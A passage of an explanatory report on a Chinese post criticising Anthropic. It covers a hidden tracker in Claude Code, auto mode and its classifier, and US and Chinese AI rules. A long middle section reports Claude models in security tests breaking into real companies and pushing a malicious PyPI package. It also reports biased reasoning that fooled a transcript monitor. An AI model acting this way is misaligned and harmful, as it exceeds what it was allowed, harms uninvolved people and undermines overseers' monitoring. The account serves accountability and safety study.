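Shihipar said that Anthropic had added the code in March as an "experiment" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said engineers had since developed stronger measures and had been "meaning to take this down for a while". Belanger (2026) reports these remarks in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, along with a Washington Post finding that resellers offered $100-a-month Claude subscriptions for as little as $12.

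The design mostly fits this explanation. The code ignored everyone on the default address, which a program built to watch Chinese users in general would not have done, and its lists consist of the companies and gateways that someone hunting resellers and distillers would look for. The timing is less reassuring, because the "experiment" stayed in public releases for about three months and Anthropic removed it only after outsiders had published it. In Belanger's report, Shihipar explains the code's purpose but not its results, such as how many requests it marked or whether anyone lost an account.

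Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a reason to look for resellers but thought the method was poor. Changing the time zone or the gateway's address was enough to defeat it, so it was most likely to catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Thereallo would have preferred an openly documented telemetry field. Resellers could have stripped out a signal they knew about, but secrecy made a program with access to people's files harder to trust. Thereallo argued that hiding this signal also made Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe.

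Users were divided over the code. Belanger quotes privacy critics who saw it as evidence that Anthropic was willing to go too far in watching its users, while Ding found a consensus on Reddit's Claude forum that it was a "reasonable, if sneaky" response to resale and distillation.

### Whether it was a backdoor

In security work, a backdoor usually means a hidden way into a system that bypasses the normal checks and lets whoever controls it do things such as run commands or copy files. None of the published analyses found that the marker gave Anthropic this ability. Penligent, a security vendor, concluded that the evidence supports a failure of transparency but not a "secret shell" (a hidden way to run commands) on developers' machines.

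The marker is more accurately described in weaker terms as undisclosed telemetry, because it carried information about the user's surroundings that Anthropic had not told users it was sending. More precisely, it was covert identification, because it was meant to sort users into groups without their knowledge. Both are serious complaints, and the second matches the post's demand for audits of "identification mechanisms".

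The Chinese authorities may have used the word "backdoor" in good faith. In another Zhihu comment translated by Ding, a user recalls that Ant Design, a set of interface components from Alibaba, once contained hidden code that covered buttons in snow on 25 December without warning the developers who used it. Many of them called that a "backdoor" too. In this looser sense, the word covers any hidden behaviour in software that people trust, which clearly includes the marker. But readers of the post or of English news reports could easily take the word to mean remote access.

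Claude Code has wide powers over a computer, and Anthropic advertises them. *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) describes a program that "pretty much has the run of any device" where it is installed, although it lacks the deep, permanent access of the worst malicious software. Those powers are a good reason to worry about anything hidden in the program, but they do not make a marker in the date line a means of control.

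A separate finding about Anthropic's desktop app comes closer to the ordinary meaning. In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff discovered that Claude Desktop for Mac was writing permission files for seven web browsers without asking, including some the user had not installed. The files allowed Anthropic's browser extension to start a program outside the browser's protective sandbox, and the app replaced them if the user deleted them. Antiy reproduced the behaviour and reported that Anthropic later added a switch for users to authorise it. Attackers could exploit such a hidden channel, for example with a malicious web page that misleads the model, but Antiy found no proof that anyone had used it to steal data. The NVDB's warning concerned Claude Code, not this app, and the post does not mention it.

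The evidence therefore partly supports the post's main charge. For about three months, Claude Code covertly sent information about some users' region and connections. That information was much narrower than the phrase "region and identity markers" suggests, and Claude Code sent it only for people using an unofficial address. The code was removed two months before the post appeared.

### The post's other claims about Claude Code

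Anthropic's public documentation is relevant to most of the post's remaining claims about the program, but it describes how the company intends the software to work and is not independent proof of its actual behavior.

| Claim in the post | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Claude Code contacted a website every few seconds | Unverified |
| It sends a site's domain to Anthropic before the user authorises the visit | Partly supported |
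| It sometimes gets around blocking mechanisms | Unverified |
| Anthropic treats every interaction and line of code as training material | Partly supported |
| A setting lets it act without asking permission | Supported |
| Auto mode became the default on 14 August | Supported for Pro, Max and Team plans |

An unnamed developer claimed that Claude Code was sending requests every few seconds, based on the logs of a proxy, a program that relays and records network requests. The claim gives no link or website address, so it can't be matched to a thread on GitHub. It dates from January 2026, months before the marker arrived, so it cannot be about the marker. The requests could be ordinary telemetry. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code by default reports figures on speed, reliability and use to Anthropic, and sends error reports to an outside service called Sentry. Anthropic states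 that the usage reports contain no code or file paths, and users can switch off both kinds of report.

**Whether domains are sent before permission.** Claude Code has a tool called WebFetch for reading web pages. Before it opens a page, it sends the site's domain to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of unsafe sites. According to Anthropic's documentation, the full address and the page's contents stay on the user's machine. So the transmission the post describes is real and Anthropic discloses it, but the post leaves out its safety purpose. It is unclear whether the domain is sent before or after the user approves the visit, because the documentation states only that the check comes before the download.

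Users can still fairly object to the check on privacy grounds. It runs even for customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, where most other reporting to Anthropic is off by default. It also continues when a user blocks "non-essential" traffic, so users have to disable it with a separate setting.

**Getting around blocks.** The post does not explain which blocks Claude Code evaded, or how. The developers may have meant the domain check, which keeps running when a user turns off non-essential traffic. That would be a poorly designed control rather than evasion. If a company's network blocks Anthropic's address, the web tool stops working until someone changes the settings, so the program obeys the block at least in that case.

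The post's claim of training on every interaction does not match Anthropic's stated policy, though many individual users do supply training data. Anthropic may train on the conversations and code of people with Free, Pro and Max accounts if their privacy setting allows it. It then keeps the data for five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. By default, it does not train on business customers' code or prompts.

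**Skipping permission prompts.** The setting "dangerously-skip-permissions" exists and works as the post describes. Anthropic calls its use "unsafe in most situations" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but users have to choose it. In the program's original default mode, Claude asked for approval before every command and every file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The setting shows that Anthropic lets users take a large risk but leaves that decision to them.

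Auto mode is the post's best example of a decision moving from the user to the system. A classifier, a separate automated check, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, confirms the date in the post. The change applied to new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and customers on the Enterprise plan or the developer interface still had to opt in.

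Anthropic argues in its defence that people were barely reading the permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks turned off. The company also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell as a session went on, to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

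The comparison probably overstates how careless people are on their own projects, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic found a smaller gap in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded those sessions, and users who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't.

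The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

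## What Anthropic's incident report shows about the three breaches

Almost everything known about the three breaches comes from Anthropic's search of its own logs. Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July and a much longer one on 9 September. The two accounts agree on most of what the models did but differ on how many breaches there were and why the models behaved as they did. The September account is more critical of both the models and the company.

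### How the breaches came to light

Anthropic began its search in response to a 21 July announcement by its rival OpenAI. OpenAI said that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), the models were trying to get the answers to the security test they were taking.

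Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked one organisation in four of them. The other two runs involved Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic did not intend the research model for general release. By 30 July the company had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

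Logs like these are strong evidence of what a model did, because they record its commands alongside its written reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that nothing else happened, because a search can miss incidents. Anthropic was in a hurry and used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out, and found no other case as severe.

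That makes four incidents in seven runs. It also means the oldest breach went undetected for about seven months. The July report had dated the earliest breach to April.

### A test with the internet left on

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The security company Irregular supplied the environments. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the company's work as stress-testing future models for leading AI developers before release.

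Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of what the company called a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed the open connection. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, as testers normally do when measuring a model's capabilities. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

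The exercises gave the models reasons to look beyond their assigned targets. One practice machine shut down after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. In the January run, Claude accidentally knocked its own target offline. Opus 4.7 still had a working target but could not find the flag. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a stuck model had plenty of time to try something else.

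### What each model did

Irregular had given Opus 4.7's fictional target almost the same name as a real company. In all four runs the model got stuck, found the real company's website and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live production data. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had identified. According to the September account, in the most aggressive run the model also downloaded every user's email address, read private data, deleted a user's account and collected chat histories. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

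In each of these runs, Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped because of this. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. When researchers later replayed the transcript and asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not.

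Mythos 5 had a more elaborate plan. It tried to get the fictional company's systems to install malicious code by publishing a package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users get their software. To register there, it needed an email address, and to get one it looked for a phone number. It couldn't find money to pay for a number, but it eventually found an email provider it could use. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database.

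Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When the security scanners began installing its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

Hakan (2026) writes in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that someone using the name Boyd had identified a suspicious PyPI package that turned out to be the one Claude uploaded. This is outside support for Anthropic's account of the upload, but not for its explanation of the model's behaviour.

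The internal research model, whose practice machine shut down, tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed that some nearby machines belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's application using basic, well-known techniques. Anthropic first wrote in September that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, but corrected this to one a day later. Much later in the run, the model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped its attack.

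The January breach involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After disabling its target, the model tried to quit the exercise, but the command to quit did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, gathered credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic has studied this breach less closely than the others and considers it no worse.

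### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not want. The company argued that Claude had instructions to attack a target and had been wrongly told it was offline. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target did not clearly prove a mistake.

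Anthropic also listed three differences from the OpenAI case. OpenAI's models had exploited a flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic had found its incidents through its own review. Its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real.

These arguments were weaker than they looked. An open connection explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after identifying it as real. Anthropic conducted the review itself, but began it two days after OpenAI's announcement. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that nothing the company had told him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest known breach had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic, Irregular and at least two of the victims had failed to notice the breaches.

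Casar also complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later. His letter shows that OpenAI had missed warnings too: one of its teams saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. But OpenAI had published a full technical report by 26 August, and Casar asked Anthropic to do the same.

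In its September reassessment, Anthropic moved much closer to the critics' view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

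Researchers tested for bias by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during its run, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise signs that the systems were real, but mostly failed to do so once it was pursuing a plan.

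The researchers also restarted the runs from chosen points, sometimes after editing the text in front of the model, to see whether it would behave differently:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
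| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | About 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None, starting where it had originally backed off | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
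| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in every replay |

The 5.5% figure undermines the most hopeful point in the July report. The internal model may have stopped by luck, so its stopping is poor evidence that more advanced models behave better. Anthropic adds that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but only if its decisions at each step are fairly independent.

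The results for Opus 4.7 partly support the operational explanation, because a clear prohibition would probably have prevented the worst of the damage. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse, because stronger evidence made it more likely to recognize that the target might be real but barely changed how often it went ahead. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, the share in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% with the stronger evidence.

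These experiments are limited because other AI models graded most of the answers and Claude sometimes played the part of the systems under attack. Anthropic also looked inside the models for signs that their stated beliefs differed from their internal state, but it regards those results as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide what they had done, or worked with other agents.

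Both explanations are therefore partly right. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, which is plausible. But although the open connection let the models out, it didn't determine what they did next. A later test also suggests this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately enabled internet access in a July test, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute first reported the incident on 4 August, and the fuller findings in October included the fake accounts described in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

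Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did identify a mistake in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other version skipped these tasks and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal range of variation. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now says that dropping the practice tasks probably made Mythos 5 behave worse.

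### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

The company then built a monitor that blocks a model's action if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules as well:

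- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before each one.
- Make sure that the exercise can be solved.
- Tell the model what it may and may not touch, in the form of instructions and not descriptions of the environment.
- Monitor the model throughout, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

These rules respond directly to the faults described in the July report. Prompts would tell Claude not to use the internet, whereas the old prompts said it had no internet access. The new instruction would still apply if the network settings were wrong.

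Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier security work had overlooked tests, especially those in third-party environments. By its own account, it transferred 150 product engineers to security as part of a campaign that began in April, before it knew of any breach. The campaign ran for months without catching the problem. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead listed the transfer among the company's responses to the incidents.

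In July Anthropic also claimed that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Casar objected that no outsider could check this without the logs. The September account gives figures for the three original incidents. The filters on public models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

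Another monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the whole environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did better, but Claude Opus 5 still took such an action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The true rates are probably lower because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was in this test.

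### METR's review

Shortly before Anthropic's disclosure, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst AI agent incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

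By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the breaches and could interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. Anthropic's summary of the terms does not mention training data, which could matter given the company's doubts about how it trained Mythos 5.

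METR's list of updates up to 5 November, about when the initial term would have ended, includes no report on these incidents. METR's review of the OpenAI case was public before Anthropic had finished arranging a review of its own incidents. For now, the explanation of the Claude breaches rests on Anthropic's analysis.

The other work METR published on Anthropic that autumn shows how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In mid-October it gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). But when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up the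 company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that significant evidence was missing.

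Evaluators on these terms can correct a company's account, and readers at least learn when something has been left out. But the evaluators depend on the company for access, which gives them a reason not to antagonise it. An auditor with legal powers would be in a stronger position.

### What the breaches do for China's case

The breaches are better evidence for Yuyuan Tantian's demand for third-party audits than anything in the post, which left them out. Anthropic puts unusual emphasis on safety, yet it missed four break-ins until a competitor's trouble prompted it to check. It found one of the four only while preparing records for an outside evaluator. About six weeks after first explaining the other three, it withdrew its central claim about what Claude had believed. Casar could ask for the logs but had not obtained them by early September. The METR investigation depended on Anthropic's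 agreement, whether or not any law required the company to disclose the breaches.

However, the audit the post describes would probably not have found the problem. The writer wanted auditors to examine American companies' "identification mechanisms", but inspecting how Claude Code identifies its users would not have uncovered an open connection in Irregular's test environments. Auditors would need to examine how companies test unreleased models to find that.

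The breaches happened during security tests, on infrastructure that Anthropic describes as separate from customer data, so they are also not evidence that Anthropic spies on its users. Claude read records about the breached organisations' users, which harmed their privacy, but the models were looking for a flag, not gathering information for Anthropic. The hidden marker in Claude Code was a different kind of failing, because Anthropic's engineers wrote it on purpose, while nobody there intended the break-ins.

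The breaches also cannot show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones. The public knows about them because OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and Anthropic then searched its logs and published what it found. A developer that did not look for breaches, or did not disclose them, would appear to have a cleaner record.

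## What rules bind AI companies in the United States and China

Yuyuan Tantian's second condition was that Washington prove its AI rules are equally effective for American companies. Washington could not have met this condition in August 2026, because almost none of the federal safety rules for frontier models were mandatory. California had mandatory rules, but the Trump administration and members of Congress were trying to override state AI laws. China's rules were also mandatory, though they mostly covered the content public AI services may generate and how companies handle data. Neither national government required third-party audits of frontier models.

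### The executive order of June 2026

The post's main evidence of American weakness is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The public release may come well after this limited one.

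Developers can refuse all of this without penalty, and the order does not require them to publish results, report incidents or accept an audit. Under one clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The review covers only cyber abilities, so a company could take part fully without showing the government how it handles users' data.

The post is right that the access period fell from 90 days to 30. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft from May, which gave the government up to 90 days. But the draft was already voluntary and contained the same licensing clause. The two texts are otherwise almost identical, so the shorter access period is the only real support for the post's claim that standards fell repeatedly.

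The reason for the change better supports the post, whose charge that Washington loosened its rules to keep its technological dominance is close to Trump's own explanation. Trump abruptly decided not to sign the May draft, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. According to Gizmodo, his adviser David Sacks had warned him that federal reviews could slow innovation, help China and eventually become mandatory. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also attributes the delay to industry complaints, although some reports blamed the absence of top chief executives from the ceremony.

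The order gave agencies until 1 August to settle the details. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, noted that the order did not define a covered model. It warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials set the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

On 4 August several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went to Washington to review a draft of the voluntary framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. This secrecy is a bigger obstacle to meeting the second condition than the missing 60 days. Washington cannot show Beijing that its rules bind American companies if only those companies know the rules and each may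 decline to follow them.

Some American developers let the government test their models. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements with the department earlier. The Congressional Research Service notes that those earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

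How much this matters depends on what Washington asks of China. If Bessent's protocol contained only voluntary best practices, the American system would already meet it, but the post's objection would be fair if he wanted China to accept binding limits on releases.

### The memorandum on national security AI

On 5 June Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This one is compulsory for military and intelligence agencies, but it affects companies only through their contracts. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. They also have 120 days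 to develop standard testing methods.

The government can therefore enforce its demands on a company that sells AI to the Pentagon. These demands protect the government as a customer but do not help a programmer find out what Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Although the memorandum bars national security agencies from unlawful surveillance, it does not limit what companies collect from their own users.

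Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June documents as a "more cautious, custodial stance" from an administration that had placed relatively few restrictions on companies. The administration is paying more attention to the risks, but the legal change is smaller because a developer without national security contracts could ignore both documents.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

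California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not cover capable models trained with less. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It makes no exception for foreign companies.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use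 of models.

The law does not require particular tests or an audit. A company that used no outside evaluators would comply by disclosing that. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but a public lawsuit would probably hurt them more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, covers the same class of large developers, requires them to publish a safety framework, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require an outside audit either. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force when the post appeared. Illinois passed a third frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026.

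It would be awkward for Washington to cite these laws as proof that rules bind American companies while it was trying to weaken them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at curbing state regulation of AI. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June two House members, one from each party, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years in return for federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

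Other federal bills would come closer to meeting the post's demands. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

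On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). These proposals show that the post's demand had support in Congress, but their prospects were poor because the parties had not reached consensus and Trump still opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported.

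### Whether Washington "repeatedly retreated"

The US government took harsher action against Anthropic in 2026 than against any other American AI developer. Yuyuan Tantian, however, wrote that the government repeatedly retreated and that each time Anthropic overstepped, nobody stopped it.

The first clash was over military use of Claude, which had entered classified American military networks in 2025. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for choosing targets without human control. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to allow "all lawful purposes". Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to requisition and modify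 the model.

Anthropic did not give way, and about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Duffy called the designation "a legally dubious power play" in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

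Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law. Meanwhile, the administration made its position general policy. The June memorandum's clause on suppliers who disable or alter AI systems is a response to this dispute, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis cited by CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

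The second clash was over the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It came ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models. The Commerce order applied even to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not easily separate them from other users, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic said the government was concerned about a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, a trick that got past the model's safeguards in limited circumstances. It replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question. CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) quotes both remarks and argues that Anthropic's closeness to the state had not protected it from a heavy commercial loss.

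This dispute ended sooner. Lowell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Added a New Security Measure* that by 1 July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic had added a new security measure to win back the administration's favour. Mythos 5 stayed restricted longer.

These cases refute the claim that nobody in Washington restrained Anthropic, but they do not show that rules bound the company. In February the government punished Anthropic for keeping a safeguard. In June it applied an export control to two named models over a weakness that Anthropic believed its rivals' models shared. Neither action dealt with user data, published test results or audits, and neither set a standard that other developers could follow.

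Some explanations of the June order had little to do with safety standards. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* count that found about five of every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics thought these warnings had helped bring about the ban. Fortune's *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (2026) traces the company's troubles to its refusal to play by "the new rules of Trump's Washington".

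Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order could persuade foreign governments and companies not to depend on American AI. A Chinese negotiator might also conclude that Washington can stop an American model within hours but has not committed to doing so under known conditions. The post's charge of retreat is therefore fair as a description of general rules, but it is wrong about the government's willingness to coerce a company.

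### Anthropic's spending on politics

The post also says that Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This is plausible, because the company disclosed spending about $3.1 million in 2025 and about $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Spending the same amount in the second quarter would bring the half-year total to about $3.2 million.

The $40 million contribution is harder to confirm in full. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. If the writer means that group, the gift accounts for half the sum.

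The post presents this spending as a way to buy power over what counts as dangerous, but omits what Anthropic was asking for. On 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's order, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory tests of the largest models by a qualified third party, and for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic was therefore already lobbying for a version of the audits that the post said Washington should impose on it.

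The essay does not settle the question of motive. CGAIG argues that mandatory testing would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers but change little for Anthropic, which already does much of it. That worry is reasonable, and it also applies to the post's own demand, because any compulsory audit favours companies that can afford one.

### China's rules

American and Chinese rules are worth comparing because Bloomberg summarised the condition as a demand for "the same" rules, and because Beijing would have trouble insisting on audits abroad that it does not require at home. The post itself does not ask American companies to follow Chinese law.

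China regulates AI mainly through rules issued by government agencies. The most important for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, it must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost every general-purpose chatbot. The regulator can inspect a service and make the provider explain its training data and algorithms. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

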